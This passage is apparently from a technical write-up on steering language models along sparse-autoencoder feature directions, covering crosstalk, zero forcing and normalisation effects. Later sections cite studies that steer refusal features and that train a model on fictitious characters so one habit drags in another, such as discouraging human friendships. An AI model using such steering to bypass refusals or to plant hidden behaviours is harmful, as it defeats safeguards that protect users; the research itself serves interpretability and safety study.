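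The measured effects of steering can differ greatly from those predicted from the overlaps between directions. One SAE feature is active on the names of months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering along its direction made the model write the digits of years, which usually follow the month.

To steer towards feature j, Chalnev and colleagues take the vector that the map associates most strongly with an increase in j, and subtract a general correction for changes that steering tends to cause regardless of the target. They compared this method with two simpler ones on nine topics. A language model rated how well the text fitted the topic and how coherent it was. The score is the product of these two ratings, each scaled to between 0 and 1.

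| Steering vector | Average best score | Score for "London" |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.217 | 0.048 |
| SAE decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.006 |
| Learned from measured effects | 0.360 | 0.538 |

The plain SAE direction beat the difference of means on only two of the nine topics. The dictionaries may be partly responsible, since BeFOND's directions made more precise edits than directions from other SAEs.

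Chalnev and colleagues chose this construction over the pseudoinverse of their map, which would correspond to zero forcing. Even a pseudoinverse could not control 16,384 features separately, because Gemma-2-2B's activations have only 2,304 dimensions. It would also amplify errors in the weakest parts of the estimated map, a problem that led radio engineers to add a constant before inverting.

### Adjusting feature strengths before encoding

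Steering changes an activation that the network has already written. A sender that knows all the active features and their directions can instead choose their strengths so that the crosstalk produces the right readings. Vompa uses such a sender as a baseline for judging decoders. With W_S for the directions of the active features and c for their adjusted strengths, the matched-filter readings are

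$$r = W^\top W_S\, c$$

An optimiser adjusts c until the lowest reading of an active feature exceeds the highest reading of an inactive one by 0.1, or until it has taken 200 steps. In simulations with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, this method identified the active features better than an ordinary linear readout.

The near-far example shows how far the adjusted strengths can be from the intended ones. Two features should read as 10 and 1, and their overlap is 0.2. Setting both readings exactly requires

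$$c_s + 0.2c_w = 10, \qquad 0.2c_s + c_w = 1$$

The solution is c_s = 10.21 and c_w = −1.04. The sender has to send the weak feature at a negative strength because the strong feature's crosstalk alone would make it read as 2. A matched filter then gives the correct answer, but a decoder that cancels interference would recover −1.04 for the weak feature.

This method can adjust only the k active strengths, so it can't set the readings of all N features. It also needs the true dictionary and the active set for every input, so it doesn't suit an outside experimenter. A network computes its own features and could in principle learn such adjustments. Vompa suggests the method as a way to make features in large models easier to read, but nobody has shown that trained models already use it.

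### What the linear account omits

Zero forcing guarantees only that the protected readings don't change before the next nonlinear step. If that step is normalisation, it can change them. In the example layer, a push of strength 10 can be adjusted to leave the readings of all 34 active features unchanged, which makes the steering vector about 2% longer. Adding this vector roughly doubles the activation's length, from 5.8 to 11.8. When normalisation then rescales the activation to a standard length, all 34 protected readings fall by about half.

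Reading directions also change with the activation, so a vector that is orthogonal to them for a small push may not remain so for a large one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists two further risks that grow with the size of the push, disturbing entangled features and moving the activation outside its usual range. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), Khan, Channawar and colleagues ran steering experiments on refusal and discarded about 24% of the results at one layer because the model's output was too degenerate. Making a vector longer to protect more features increases these risks.

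Some features should move together. Steering towards "dog" should also raise "animal", and protecting "animal" would create a combination that never occurred in training. Khan and colleagues found that SAE features with many close neighbours needed smaller pushes to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points. The rank correlation between crowding and the required push was −0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and weaker in most other cases. They suggest that steering also activates neighbours that promote refusal. If so, protecting those neighbours would remove part of the intended effect.

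Later layers can also produce a side effect without any overlap. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictitious characters with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Steering the trained model towards the duck style also made it discourage friendships, in up to 70% of responses at the most effective layer and strength. The same steering did not have this effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

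Hahm and colleagues then removed the second habit's direction from the steering vector, but the habit still appeared in up to 60% of responses for Ducky, and in up to 70% and 80% for two other characters. The direction they removed was a difference of means, so the habit may have persisted partly because they protected a writing direction. But prompting the model to explain science like a duck also produced the unwanted habit in 45% of responses, which suggests that the model infers one habit from the other. A constraint at the steered layer can't prevent later layers from making that inference.

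Training the model beforehand to unlearn the second habit did stop later fine-tuning on the first habit from bringing out the second. Like zero forcing, this works only for side effects that someone has already identified.
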